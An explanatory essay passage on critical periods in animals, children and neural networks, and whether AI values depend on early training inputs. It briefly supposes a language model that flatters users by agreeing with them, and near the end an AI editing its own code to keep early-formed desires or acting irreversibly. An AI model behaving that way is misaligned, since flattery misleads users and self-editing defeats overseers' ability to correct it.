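The age at which someone starts learning a language seems to matter too. Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006), tested 22 deaf people on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast, half of whom had started learning the sign language by age ten. The early learners did much better on a false-belief test. This does not necessarily contradict Pyers and Senghas, whose adults had at least learned a simple sign language in childhood.

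Morgan and Kegl also asked people to retell a silent cartoon in which a man sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes and argues with himself about whether to return it. People who had learned to sign after the age of ten could still describe mental states in the story. So even people who failed the stricter test had some awareness of other minds. Neither task measured whether these people cared about others.

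Failed construction describes the homesigners' trouble with false beliefs reasonably well, but it does not explain why children with no language to learn created one. They must have had some disposition to find or produce language-like structure, which became fully effective only once they were together.

### Finches that restored their song

Nobody can repeat what happened to the Nicaraguan children, who were not part of an experiment, but Fehér, Wang and colleagues tested a comparable case in birds in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009). A young male zebra finch normally learns his song by copying adult males. They raised 17 males without one, keeping them with their mothers until 30 days of age and then alone until at least 120 days. The males' songs were abnormal, with overlong or stuttered syllables and an irregular rhythm.

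The researchers then put each of 13 young males with an isolated male as his only tutor. The pupils copied nearly all of their tutors' syllables but changed them in consistent ways. They reproduced syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened the longer ones. One tutor's 367-millisecond syllable, for example, lasted 243 milliseconds in his pupil's song. When a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils reduced it to 20–30% of their own. Twelve of the 13 pupils had songs closer to normal than their tutor's on at least one of the three timescales the researchers measured.

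Some of these pupils later became tutors, and their pupils did too. On average, the sound of the later generations' songs had moved about three-quarters of the way from isolate song to normal song on the researchers' main summary measure, but rhythm had moved less than half of the way. The researchers also started a colony with one isolated male and three females. Song there moved towards normal in a similar way, and rhythm recovered more than it had in the pairs.

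Fehér and colleagues summarise this process with a simple equation:

pupil's song = inherited part + *c* × tutor's song + other influences

If *c* were 1, pupils would copy faithfully apart from random errors, and the song could drift in any direction over the generations. If *c* is less than 1, each pupil's song moves part of the way back towards a typical form. The researchers estimated *c* at 0.86 for one set of sound features, so this movement was fairly weak but consistent.

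These results complicate both failed construction and the default account. Zebra finches have an inborn bias towards normal song, but it is most visible when a young bird has a song to copy, so a researcher who studied only isolated males might reasonably conclude that they had no such bias. Similarly, a learner's behaviour without an input may not reveal its prior, because the prior might have little effect until the learner gets some input, even a bad one.

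It is unclear whether anything similar happens with values. Song and language are abilities, and in both, unusually, learners supply each other with the missing input. Fehér and colleagues did not test whether females prefer the later generations' songs to those of the isolates, which would have been evidence about a value. The recovery also did not help the founders, since it was their pupils who sang more normally.

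### Do early conditions predict adult ones?

The main objection to the strategy account is that childhood is often a poor guide to the rest of a long life. A young cricket meets the same spiders its mother met a few days earlier. But a long-lived animal may go through many good and bad years after it grows up, so *Developmental plasticity* concludes that predictive responses should be rare in such species.

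A forecast can lose its value quickly. Suppose, as before, that in each period a harsh world turns kind with probability 0.35 and a kind world turns harsh with probability 0.15. Over the long run, the world is kind 70% of the time. If a learner knows for certain that its world is harsh when it reaches adulthood, the probability of a kind world is 0.35 one period later. After five periods it is 0.68, almost the same as if the learner had known nothing.

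*Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) models development in a changing world of this sort. When one kind of world was more common and adulthood lasted twice as long as childhood, the best policy was to ignore all cues and build for the more common world. Ignoring cues was also best when they were only 55% reliable. For a long-lived animal, these results favour the default account over the strategy account. But the animals in this model could not adjust as adults, which is a questionable assumption for humans.

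One reply is that human environments may be more stable than those of other long-lived animals. *Placental, Matrilineal, and Epigenetic Mechanisms Promoting Environmentally Adaptive Development* suggests that technology and culture have made them so. This reply works only if the particular hardship a child experiences tends to last, which it doesn't when a child moves from an institution to a family.

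A stronger reply is that early hardship predicts the state of the animal's own body. If hunger or illness in infancy does permanent damage and shortens life, reproducing early makes sense even if conditions improve. *Can environmental conditions experienced in early life influence future generations?* calls this an internal predictive adaptive response and describes the result as making the "best of a bad job". The explanation requires only that early damage tends to last.

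Frankenhuis and Walasek cite evidence for this version. British women who had a life-shortening disease in childhood tended to have their first child younger, even when the disease was unrelated to poverty or an absent father. Food supplies for wild macaques in Southeast Asia are so erratic that scarcity in infancy doesn't predict scarcity in adulthood, yet infants whose mothers were physiologically stressed grew faster. *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate* concludes that predictive responses in long-lived species are internal. But both findings are observational, and neither shows that the affected individuals had more surviving offspring than they would have otherwise.

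This reply also works better for illness and hunger than for a lack of company or affection, because the reasoning applies only if the child is physically harmed. One proposed marker of such harm is shortened telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes. According to Frankenhuis and Walasek, recent work suggests that threat may shorten them while deprivation does not. If so, the best defence of the strategy account does not cover deprivation in the strict sense.

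Researchers also disagree about how often children in the past went without care. *What is the expected human childhood?* questions the common view that most human childhoods were safe and well supplied. If care was often lacking, natural selection could have produced a useful response to its absence. Ellis, Sheridan and colleagues (2022) try to combine this kind of evolutionary explanation for children's responses to adversity with the distinction between threat and deprivation, which addresses how experience changes the brain.

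How much care was missing probably matters. Many human infants must have had a mother who was ill, overworked or often absent, so a strategy for coping with less care could plausibly have evolved. But a human or monkey infant with no caregiver at all would have died. Harlow's monkeys were isolated for six months from birth, which none of their ancestors could have survived, so their rocking and huddling were unlikely to be an evolved strategy.

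## Why late input may fail to repair an early gap

Covering a kitten's good eye repairs the effects of early deprivation in the other eye only if it is done soon enough. The usual explanation is that the brain becomes harder to change with age. Artificial neural networks do not age, but they can also fail to recover from poor early input, which suggests that learning itself sometimes interferes with later repair.

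### Brakes on the adult brain

The biological explanation, which the neuroscientist Takao Hensch reviewed in 2004, starts with inhibition, the signals some nerve cells use to quieten others. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* describes mice that lack an enzyme for making the inhibitory chemical GABA. Closing one eye does not make these animals' cortex respond more to the other eye unless they receive benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen GABA's effect. The critical period therefore seems to begin only once inhibition has matured, and *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* adds that it begins early if inhibition matures early. Later, meshes of protein and sugar called perineuronal nets form around certain inhibitory cells, and the period ends. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, report that breaking up these nets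 in adult animals restores plasticity, the ability to change with experience. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several other molecular "brakes" whose removal has a similar effect. On this account, the adult cortex could still change a good deal if these brakes did not prevent it.

### Networks that saw blurred images first

Artificial networks have no GABA or perineuronal nets, but Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, were the first to show that deep networks, which pass their input through many layers of weights, can have something like a critical period. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they removed the fine detail from each image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After a certain number of epochs, or passes through the training images,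 they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. However long the blur lasted, the network saw as many sharp images as one that had never seen blur.

If the training images stayed blurred past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was much higher, up to three times the usual level. In tests that blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training, the network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, when it would normally still be improving quickly. The same blur later in training did little or no harm. Kittens show a similar pattern when experimenters close one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

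Some other deficits did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs, or on photographs with swapped category labels, soon caught up once the data were correct. Replacing the images with random noise did harm, but less than blurring them. Blurring was worse because the networks learned to manage without fine detail, whereas they learned nothing about photographs from noise. Achille and colleagues compare the noise to raising an animal in darkness, which prolongs its critical period.

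A little blur may even be useful. Newborns see poorly, and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a proposal that poor vision encourages their brains to combine information over larger areas. The proposal is compatible with the network results, in which blur did little damage if it ended early enough.

To find out what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured their Fisher information, which is roughly how much a network's answers change when its weights change slightly. For a small change δ in the weights, the shift in predicted probabilities is approximately proportional to δ·*F*δ, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix. They used the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries to measure the overall strength of the network's connections. This sum rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy kept slowly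 improving. The networks were most sensitive to blur at about the time the sum peaked.

Achille and colleagues also measured the Fisher information in each layer separately. A network that had seen only sharp images relied mostly on its middle layers. One that had seen blurred images for 100 epochs relied more on its later layers, and continued to after the images became sharp. When the blur ended sooner, the network partly reorganised itself. They concluded that early training creates strong connections suited to the early data, and that later training mostly works within that arrangement. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the Fisher information directly to see whether the sensitivity to blur would change.

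### Two inputs that compete

The blur affected everything the network saw. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) instead gave networks two inputs, as an animal has two eyes. One set of layers processed the left half of each photograph, another processed the right half, and the network then combined the results. The researchers blurred only the right half at first, then trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

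They wanted to know which half each unit, or artificial neuron, in the network's last layer responded to. To find out, they held one half of the picture fixed and varied the other. If *L* is how much a unit's activity varies with the left half and *R* is how much it varies with the right, the unit's score is

(*L* − *R*) ÷ (*L* + *R*)

A score of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 means only the right, and 0 means both equally. Normally, most units scored close to 0. After a long period of early blur, they responded almost entirely to the left half, even though the right half had then been sharp for 180 epochs. The network's accuracy fell much less, because half a picture is often enough to recognise an object.

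In another experiment, both halves were always sharp, but early in training they came from different photographs. Afterwards, almost every unit responded to only one half. Wiesel had seen the same pattern in monkeys with a squint, whose eyes point at different things.

This kind of mismatch did more damage when the task required both inputs. The researchers trained a network to identify human actions from two frames of a video, where the movement between the frames is an important clue. Pairing frames from unrelated videos early in training reduced the network's final accuracy by up to 20%.

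### A network with two pathways

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) explains this competition with a network simple enough that we can calculate what it will do. A linear network only multiplies and adds. Suppose two pathways, A and B, receive the same information, and the network's answer is the sum of their outputs. Pathway A multiplies its input by two weights in turn, *p* and *q*, so its strength is *a* = *pq*. Pathway B has strength *b*. The correct answer requires a total strength of *s*, so the remaining error is *s* − *a* − *b*.

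Training reduces the squared error. The effect of changing *p* depends on the size of *q*, so *p* changes at a rate of *q* × error, and *q* changes at a rate of *p* × error. The strength *a* then changes at a rate of (*p*² + *q*²) × error, which equals 2*a* × error if the two weights are equal. The same reasoning applies to B. If we choose the unit of time so that the 2 disappears, we get

rate of change of *a* = *a* × (*s* − *a* − *b*)

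rate of change of *b* = *b* × (*s* − *a* − *b*)

Each pathway therefore grows in proportion to its own strength, and only while some error remains.

Let *s* be 1, and let both pathways start at 0.01. If both learn from the start, they grow equally and each finishes at 0.5. Suppose instead that we block B, keeping *b* at 0.01, until *a* has reached 0.98. The remaining error is then 1 − 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.01. When B can learn again, it starts growing at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, about a hundredth of its starting rate without the block. It also has very little time to grow before the error is gone. Both pathways now grow by the same percentage at every moment, so *a* stays 98 times as large as *b*. When they add up to 1, *b* is 1 ÷ 99, or about 0.0101, barely above its starting value of 0.01.

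We can do the same calculation for shorter blocks.

| Strength of A when B starts learning | Length of the block | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.98 | 9.3 | 0.01 |

Most of the harm happens early. When *a* is only 0.10, the network still has nearly all of its learning to do, but B has already lost most of its eventual share. Blocking B after both pathways have reached 0.5 changes nothing, because no error remains to correct.

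More layers make the competition more unequal. With *D* layers and equal weights within each pathway, a pathway's growth is proportional to its strength raised to the power 2 − 2/*D*. With four layers, this power is 1.5, and if B starts learning when *a* is 0.10, B finishes at about 0.016 instead of 0.09.

The outcome is very different if B carries information that A lacks. Suppose the task also involves a second feature, which A cannot detect. B's strength for this feature starts at 0.01 and its target is 1, so the error is 0.99, and nothing A has learned reduces it. B's strength grows at a rate of *b*(1 − *b*) and reaches 0.99 after about 9.2 units of time. This is as fast as it would have grown without the block, so starting late has done no permanent harm.

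This example is a special case of the equations in the 2023 paper, with two layers and equal weights. The paper mostly simulates deeper networks with several features, and the results follow the same pattern. In a four-layer network, blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature. Blocking it for the same length of time in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

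Kleinman and colleagues also tested what happens when the blocked pathway can supply information that the open one can't. They permanently removed the open pathway's ability to represent one feature. After the block ended, the previously blocked pathway learned only that feature. In 1972, R. W. Guillery found something similar in animals. He closed one eye and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye later became useful only for the part of the scene that the damaged area could not see.

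The two-pathway model explains why a network might make no use of a late input, but not why its overall performance would suffer, since the two strengths always add up to *s*. To study performance, Kleinman and colleagues trained a network to fill in the missing entries in a table of 100 by 100 numbers. A network that had first trained on a table with a more complicated pattern filled in the second table less accurately, at least when it was given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. When it was given 3,000 or more, the earlier training made no difference. Many tables are consistent with a small number of entries, and the earlier training influenced which of them the network produced.

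The model may also be a poor description of a real visual cortex. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that early vision lets the cortex build detectors for combinations of features, which it cannot build without experience. They reject the idea that early vision drives a competition for cortical space.

### When a substitute already works

One conjecture from the two-pathway model is that a learner ignores a late input when a substitute already satisfies the training signal, the error or reward that drives learning. Applying this to values is speculative, because none of these experiments measured a value. Suppose, for example, that a language model has learned to agree with users because they rate agreement highly, and its developers later want it to care about accuracy. If they train it on cases where the accurate answer is also the agreeable one, there will be almost no error to correct. A much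 smaller number of cases where the two answers differ might change the model more.

The results with noise fit this conjecture. A network can learn to name many objects from blurred photographs, so it already has a partly successful method when training on sharp ones begins. Training on noise teaches it no such method, and did less harm than training on blurred photographs.

Changing the training signal also helped. In the video experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames before it learned to name the actions. One frame often helps fill in the other, so this training rewarded the network for using both. Mismatched frames early in training then did little harm to its final accuracy.

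If the conjecture is right, temporarily removing the substitute should allow the learner to learn from the late input. In the two-pathway model, switching A off leaves a large error, and *b* grows from 0.01 to 1. When A comes back, the total is almost twice what it should be, and both pathways shrink by the same proportion until each is about 0.5, so the recovery is permanent.

Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) found a recovery of this kind in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*. They kept one eye of each mouse closed for three weeks, until after the usual critical period. This roughly halved the cortex's response to that eye. They then silenced the good eye for a day or two with an injected drug. Responses to the deprived eye rose to normal and stayed there for weeks, and the good eye recovered fully. Silencing the good eye also worked in cats. *Human deprivation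 amblyopia* cites reports of people whose weak eye improved after they lost or damaged the good one.

Sewing the good eye shut for a week produced only a temporary improvement in the mice. A closed eye still sends some signals to the brain, so closing it may not have removed the substitute completely. But Fong and colleagues suspect that silencing an eye also makes the cortex more changeable, an effect the two-pathway model doesn't include.

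The male sheep and goats raised by foster mothers are harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because they still preferred the foster species after three years with none of its members to court. Removing a substitute is therefore not always enough to repair a value, at least if the learner keeps wanting the substitute.

### Larger training steps

The damage in artificial networks may be less permanent than it first seemed. In their main experiments, Achille and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate, which determines how much the weights change at each step, so the network could make only small changes by the time the sharp images arrived. They still found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was a fiftieth of their usual starting rate.

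Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and got a similar loss of accuracy. Almost all of the loss disappeared when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value at the end of the blur. The same reset completely removed the loss in networks that had trained on only 1,000 images before seeing the full set. The period Achille and colleagues found is therefore better described as sensitive than critical.

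But a gap that affects only part of what a network learns may be harder to repair. When Pawlak blurred the images in only some of the ten categories, the network kept confusing those categories with others. Overall accuracy could stay high, which made the problem easy to miss. Resetting the learning rate was also less effective.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers a possible explanation of why large steps help. In a network with more than two layers, a solution that relies on a single pathway is "sharp", meaning a small change in the weights can increase the error steeply. Large steps overshoot such a solution, so training bounces back and forth around it. Kim and Lee prove that dividing the strength equally among *H* pathways multiplies the sharpness by *H* to the power 2/*D* − 1, where *D* is the number of layers.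 For two pathways with four layers each, this is about 0.71. The bouncing therefore moves strength towards the weaker pathway until the solution is flat enough for the step size.

With two layers, the factor is exactly 1, so splitting the task between the pathways makes the solution no flatter, and the numbers in the table still hold. Deeper networks are an exception to the conjecture because the weaker pathway gains strength after the stronger one has taken over nearly the whole task, even though the weaker one has nothing new to contribute.

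### Language models that start a language late

Adults may find a new language harder to learn than children do because mastering a first language makes any learner less able to change. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on language models with 125 and 137 million weights. Some trained on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and then on 600 million tokens of English. Others trained on both languages together from the start.

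The models that started English late learned it at least as well as the others. Extending training from six to 48 passes through each language did not make a late start any worse. The models also forgot their first language quickly, whereas adults who move abroad generally keep theirs. The models behaved more like people only when the researchers penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language. This penalty made them retain more of that language and learn English much less well.

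This is strong evidence against the idea that successful learning always closes a critical period, but it does not contradict the conjecture about substitutes. Knowing German is not enough to predict English text, so a model trained on German still makes many errors that training on English can correct.

A second language is also different from an expected input that never came. The deaf Nicaraguans who had no usable language until late in childhood are a closer match. Constantinescu and colleagues did not try to reproduce that situation, because a model would first have to train on something other than language. In their nearest experiment, models that learned the programming language Java before English did better on a test of English grammar than most of those that had started with another human language, although the differences may have been due to chance.

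### Networks that gradually learn more slowly

A network can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it has a substitute. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

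Models with 5 or 12 million weights learned Vietnamese more slowly from the second cycle on. Larger models at first got better at learning it, presumably because the other languages helped, but eventually they declined too. A model with 83 million weights declined after the seventh cycle. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language cannot be the only cause.

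The researchers summarised the relationship between size and decline with a formula:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

Here *P* is the number of weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling *P* multiplies *T* by about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model trained had 314 million weights. The decline was fairly small, and the models still learned Vietnamese, but more slowly.

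*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a possibly related problem in OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights. A version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens predicted text better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But after both had learned to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did 2 to 3% worse on several tests. A model with seven billion weights showed no such effect at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the formula of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues.

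The longer-trained model seems to have been easily damaged rather than resistant to change. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Making smaller changes in later training can limit the damage, but it also limits how much the model learns. A late input may therefore fail because developers cannot make large enough changes to teach it without damaging other things the model has learned.

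One possible remedy is stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that language models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from later training. Achille and colleagues had found that more weight decay made the critical period for blurred images longer and less sharply defined. How long a network stays easy to change therefore depends partly on settings that its developers choose before training.

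## Whether an AI can be said to expect inputs

It sounds odd to say that a network trained on blurred photographs expected sharp ones. "Expect" has at least three meanings here, and people who disagree about whether an AI system needs something like an upbringing often have different meanings in mind.

### Three senses of "expect"

A learner expects an input in the *evolutionary* sense if natural selection shaped its design in environments that contained the input. It expects an input in the *functional* sense if its way of learning gives the intended result only when the input is present. It expects an input in the *developers'* sense if its developers assumed its training would contain the input.

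A kitten expects patterned light in both the evolutionary and functional senses, but an animal can expect an input in one sense without the other. Mice also evolved with light, but the tuning of their visual cortex doesn't depend on it.

The evolutionary sense of "expect" hardly applies to a language model. Scott Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, suggests that training is a kind of evolution, and that people use certain models widely because those models are useful. This is partly right, since developers do keep designs that learn well from human writing and drop the rest. But they have mostly selected for accurate prediction and useful products, and that selection seems unlikely to have produced designs that rely on inputs that matter only to a model's values.

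A language model can be said to expect inputs in the functional sense, but only relative to somebody's purpose. Pretraining penalises only bad predictions. If nobody in the training text ever admitted a mistake, the model could still predict that kind of text very well, so nothing would be missing by the standard of its own training. Examples of people admitting mistakes would count as a missing input only if the developers wanted an assistant that admits its own.

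In the developers' sense, "expect" describes what people assume, not a property of the learner. Developers who train an assistant on short, polite conversations might assume that pretraining has already shown the model how honest people behave under pressure. If they are wrong, it may not matter, because the model may not need those examples. The mistake is worrying when the model needs the input that the developers wrongly assume is there.

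A reward-driven agent learns by trial and error to get more of a reward that its programmers define. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, gave Viteri an imaginary example. A program wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years. The family's affection teaches the program nothing, because nothing converts it into a reward. An agent rewarded for making people smile would need to meet people. So the inputs such an agent expects, in the functional sense, depend on its reward. Its programmers, like a language model's developers, can also make unchecked assumptions about what it will encounter.

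### The argument from animals to AI

With these senses separated, the argument from animals to AI runs as follows:

1. Human values need expected inputs.
2. The values of AI systems also depend on inputs, which developers assume the training contains.
3. Later training does not repair the gap that a missing input leaves.
4. Developers must therefore supply the inputs early.

The conclusion doesn't strictly need the premise about humans. If AI systems depend on certain inputs and later training cannot make up for their absence, developers should supply those inputs early, whatever is true of children. The human case only makes the other premises more believable, and it can do so only if children and AI systems depend on their inputs in the same way. The comparison therefore has to rest on the functional sense of "expect", since the evolutionary sense barely fits AI and the developers' sense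 doesn't fit children.

### How much do genes specify?

If genes specified human values in detail, a missing experience could do those values little harm, and the premise that human values depend on experience would be false. Evidence from animals supports the premise for some preferences and fears, while evidence from Romanian orphans is mixed. AI researchers have argued about the premise on more theoretical grounds.

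In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner compares the genome to a developer who wants an AI system to care about trees. The trained system will probably have a concept of a tree, but the developer can't write code in advance to find it, because they can't know which parts of the network will encode it. Turner thinks the same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death, because the cortex probably starts out wired largely at random. Genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces, since the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, but not one that fires whenever a person thinks about death.

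An inherited circuit could access a given concept if most people stored it in roughly the same place, but Turner objects that people blind from birth have a very different layout of cortical areas. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lose whatever that circuit contributes to caring about others. Turner concludes that there is probably no such circuit, and by August 2022 put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at about 3%.

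Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into *shard theory*, according to which people build their values out of simple inherited rewards. When a hungry baby tastes sugar, for example, the reward strengthens whatever she did to get it, such as grabbing a juice pouch in front of her. Once she has some idea of what is in the room, it also strengthens turning around to reach juice behind her. Eventually she has a "shard", a set of learned influences that steer her towards juice in situations like those where she got it before. She comes to want juice itself and not just the reward, because she got it by thinking about juice rather than about the reward.

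On this theory, concern for other people also depends on experience. Turner and Pope suggest that an inherited response to smiles could reward a person for helping children, mostly when they help face to face. This would explain why many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. It would also make the company of other people an expected input for learning to care about them.

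A critical review published with Turner's essay objects that evolution had built systems for fear and hunger long before the cortex existed. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, which ties its concepts to those older systems. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but knew of no evidence that genes have meaningful access to abstract concepts. Even if the reviewer is right, a person still has to learn what a weapon is, so a good deal still depends on experience.

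The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory leaves far too much to experience. Miller cites twin studies of 17,804 traits, in which average heritability was 0.49 and growing up in the same family usually made a negligible difference. Many political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable. Heritability also often increases with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that heritability should instead fall with age if genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience determined the rest.

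Byrnes, whose work influenced shard theory, has a plausible answer to the point about age. People who inherit similar rewards will tend to settle into similar ways of living, but only after they have had time to try different ones. A child who has never heard an argument for authoritarian rule can't be drawn to it, whatever their genes. Pope adds that shard theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation, close to the average Miller cites.

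There is a more basic difficulty with using heritability here, because it measures differences between people:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Suppose people's scores for concern about others have a variance of 50 from genes and 50 from everything else, so heritability is 0.5. Suppose also that missing a certain early input lowers a person's score by 40 points, which is a huge effect. If a fraction *f* of people miss the input, regardless of their genes, the total variance rises by *f*(1 − *f*) × 40². When one person in 10,000 misses it, the variance rises by only 0.16 and heritability is still 0.50. When one in ten misses it, the variance rises by 144 and heritability falls to 0.20.

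An input can therefore be indispensable and still have almost no measurable effect in twin studies, because practically all the twins received it. For the same reason, the small effect of family environment suggests that the differences between ordinary families matter little, but not that a child could do without a family.

Miller accepts that people need outside inputs. Following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, Miller argues that the genome leaves out information that the environment can be relied on to provide. Lungs, for instance, grow properly only in air with the right gases, though nobody would say they learn their structure from the air. This is very close to the idea of an expected input, so Miller's critique does little to weaken the premise.

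Researchers still disagree about how elaborate the inherited part is, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. Byrnes guesses that describing our inherited rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If Miller is right that we inherit a rich set of specialised adaptations, thousands of lines may be far too few for the inherited rewards.

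### Yudkowsky's detached lever

*Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises a different objection to the premise that AI values depend on assumed inputs. The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain seizes an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries the control lever off its bridge and installs it in his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it operated, which he left behind.

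Yudkowsky thinks that people who propose to raise a kind AI by giving it kind parents overlook the machinery that natural selection gave children. A good upbringing helps to make a child kind because this machinery responds to it. The machinery is easy to miss because every child has it and only the upbringing varies. A lizard sent to college would not absorb human culture, and an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want to make them after a loving childhood.

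The objection also has a biological basis. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a connection from the sensor to the fur. Yudkowsky argues that kindness in response to good parents is likewise harder to design than kindness regardless of upbringing. A programmer who could build the first could more easily build the second, and an AI built that way would not need the upbringing.

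This is a strong objection to copying a human childhood. It shows that an AI's design determines which inputs have an effect, but not that its values need no inputs. Yudkowsky was also thinking of programmers who would write a response line by line. The developers of a language model rely on training data for nearly all of its behaviour, so kindness that depends on no input is not an obvious alternative for them.

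Viteri argues that training data matter more than design in any sufficiently capable AI. For instance, the best way to predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to examine the model's weights. Viteri expects that octopuses capable of inventing modern AI would have fairly human values, because they would have needed to cooperate on a very large scale to build the computers. But Viteri also thinks AI may become smart before it becomes wise, and this argument would be little comfort if an AI became powerful first.

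Byrnes's main reply was that an environment becomes training data only when someone specifies how it changes the learner. A system that watched a family through a video camera and learned to predict the next frame would learn that people say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry. If its programmers also gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video. A child says "I'm hungry" to get food and plays with other children because of a drive to play, but the predictor would have neither motive.

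Both seem to be partly right. Training on descriptions of kind people is enough for a language model to imitate one, without any inherited drive. But the model does need text from which it can learn what kind people do, whereas a child may need other people's kindness. Treating the model kindly during pretraining would have no effect unless the treatment became part of the text. Something would also still have to make the kind persona the model's usual one.

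### Social drives plus life experience

Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's objection for a future AI that learns more like a brain, and proposes building the machinery it would lack. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, more than 90% of the total, and a smaller steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains the innate drives. Researchers would work out how the human social drives operate, write similar ones into an AI's reward, and then give the AI suitable experience. Byrnes expects prosocial values only if the AI has both the drives and the experience. Wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving human families can still be dangerous, because they have different drives.

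The best argument for this proposal is that we already know of one process that sometimes produces people who care about others. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble anyway.

A weakness is that "sufficiently human-like" may be very hard to achieve. Byrnes admits that the AI would differ from every human in some respects, such as having no human body or community to grow up in, and that researchers would probably copy the drives imperfectly. So they could not assume the AI would turn out as people do. They would need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which nobody yet does in enough detail.

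Not all human drives are desirable, either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) warns that an AI that inherits human motivations may inherit aggression and a desire for power. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind compassion are separate enough from those behind pleasure in other people's misfortune that developers could strengthen one and weaken the other, though probably with side effects.

David Jilk and three colleagues proposed something similar in 2017. They would first give an AI basic drives that promote social interaction, then raise it among people. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they reasoned that our extensive knowledge of human drives would help us anticipate dangers and plan the AI's training. The review also notes an opposing concern, that an AI only loosely modelled on the brain might lack the safeguards of an exact copy.

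In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk argues that nobody will be able to prove an advanced AI safe, so a kind of mind we have long experience of raising is a better bet than an alien one. The argument is reasonable if the resemblance is close. But one reader objected that small errors could matter a lot, since a mind very close to an ordinary human one might still be paranoid or want to rule the world. Human institutions can usually restrain such a person but might not be able to restrain an AI.

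### Can later experience fill the gap?

Byrnes also gives the best reason to doubt that the effects of early gaps last. He says that, as a first approximation, we should mostly forget about the AI's childhood, because a brain-like AI would keep learning after it left its training environment. Over time it would settle into ways of thinking and acting that suited its drives and the real world, just as adults who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them.

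Byrnes then qualifies this by pointing out that people from very different cultures have lastingly different ideas of a good life. An AI might also do something irreversible before later experience changed its desires, or it might be able to edit its own code and so preserve desires it had formed early. In either case, its early training would matter a great deal, even if later experience could in principle have corrected its effects.

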